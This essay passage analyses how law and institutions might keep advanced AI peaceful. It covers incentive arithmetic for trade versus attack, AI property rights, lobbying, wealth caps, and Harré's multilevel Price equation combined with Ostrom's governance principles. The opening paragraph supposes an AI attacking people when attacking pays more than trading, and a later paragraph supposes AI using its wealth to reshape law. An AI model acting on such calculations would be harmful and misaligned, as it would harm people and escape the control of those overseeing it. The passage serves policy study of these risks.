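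Suppose an AI could gain 60 by attacking people, or 10 a year by trading with them for ten years. Trade is worth 100 if the law protects the AI's earnings, which gives it reason to keep the peace, but nothing if anyone may confiscate them. Even with that protection, the peace could end if people's work later became worth only 1 a year to the AI, because ten years of trade would then bring 10, less than the 60 from attacking. People might still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that AI would do better to leave those jobs to them, but that doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on.

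This proposal depends even more on the law staying fair. AI with property could hire lobbyists and fund campaigns, and Bostrom warned in 2004 that powerful competitors might take people's property by legislation as well as by force. AI could also pay for its own repairs, which in Lo and Zhao's model removes a reason for it to help people. Salib and Goldstein want AI to have something to lose, while Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI may own so that people don't lose influence. Legislators could try to do both by granting contract rights and capping wealth, but they would have to defend the cap against the richest parties it applied to.

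In *From Firms to Computation* (2025), the complexity researcher Michael Harré extends George Price's equation to several levels, so that it can track selection both among the agents inside a firm and among firms. His framework for institutions combines this with principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that had managed fisheries, forests and water successfully. For example, the people a rule affects should be able to help change it, and those who monitor compliance should answer to them.

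Such an equation can, for example, track the share of cautious AI agents across two equally large firms, one where 80% of the agents are cautious and one where 20% are. Inside each firm, managers copy the faster agents, so cautious agents multiply 2% less than the others. If the law makes firms pay for the harm their agents do, the more cautious firm might grow by 10% while the other stays the same size. The overall share of cautious agents then rises by about 1.1 percentage points. If legislators repeal the law and the less cautious firm grows by 10% instead, the share falls by about 1.7 points. The agents are the same in both cases, so a regulator who watched only their behaviour inside each firm would not see that a different firm was growing.

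Harré's approach could therefore give early warning that the law had begun to favour harmful conduct, provided someone outside the drifting institutions does the measuring. But the equation can't be used to determine which conduct is harmful. The people affected have to judge that, which is why Ostrom's principles matter to the framework.

Those principles worked where people could make trouble for one another, as the fishermen of Alanya could. If an AI-run company needs neither the labour nor the goodwill of the people around it, their seat on its board depends on legislators, who gave them that right and could take it away. A constitution could require a referendum before anyone removed the right, but someone would still have to enforce the result.
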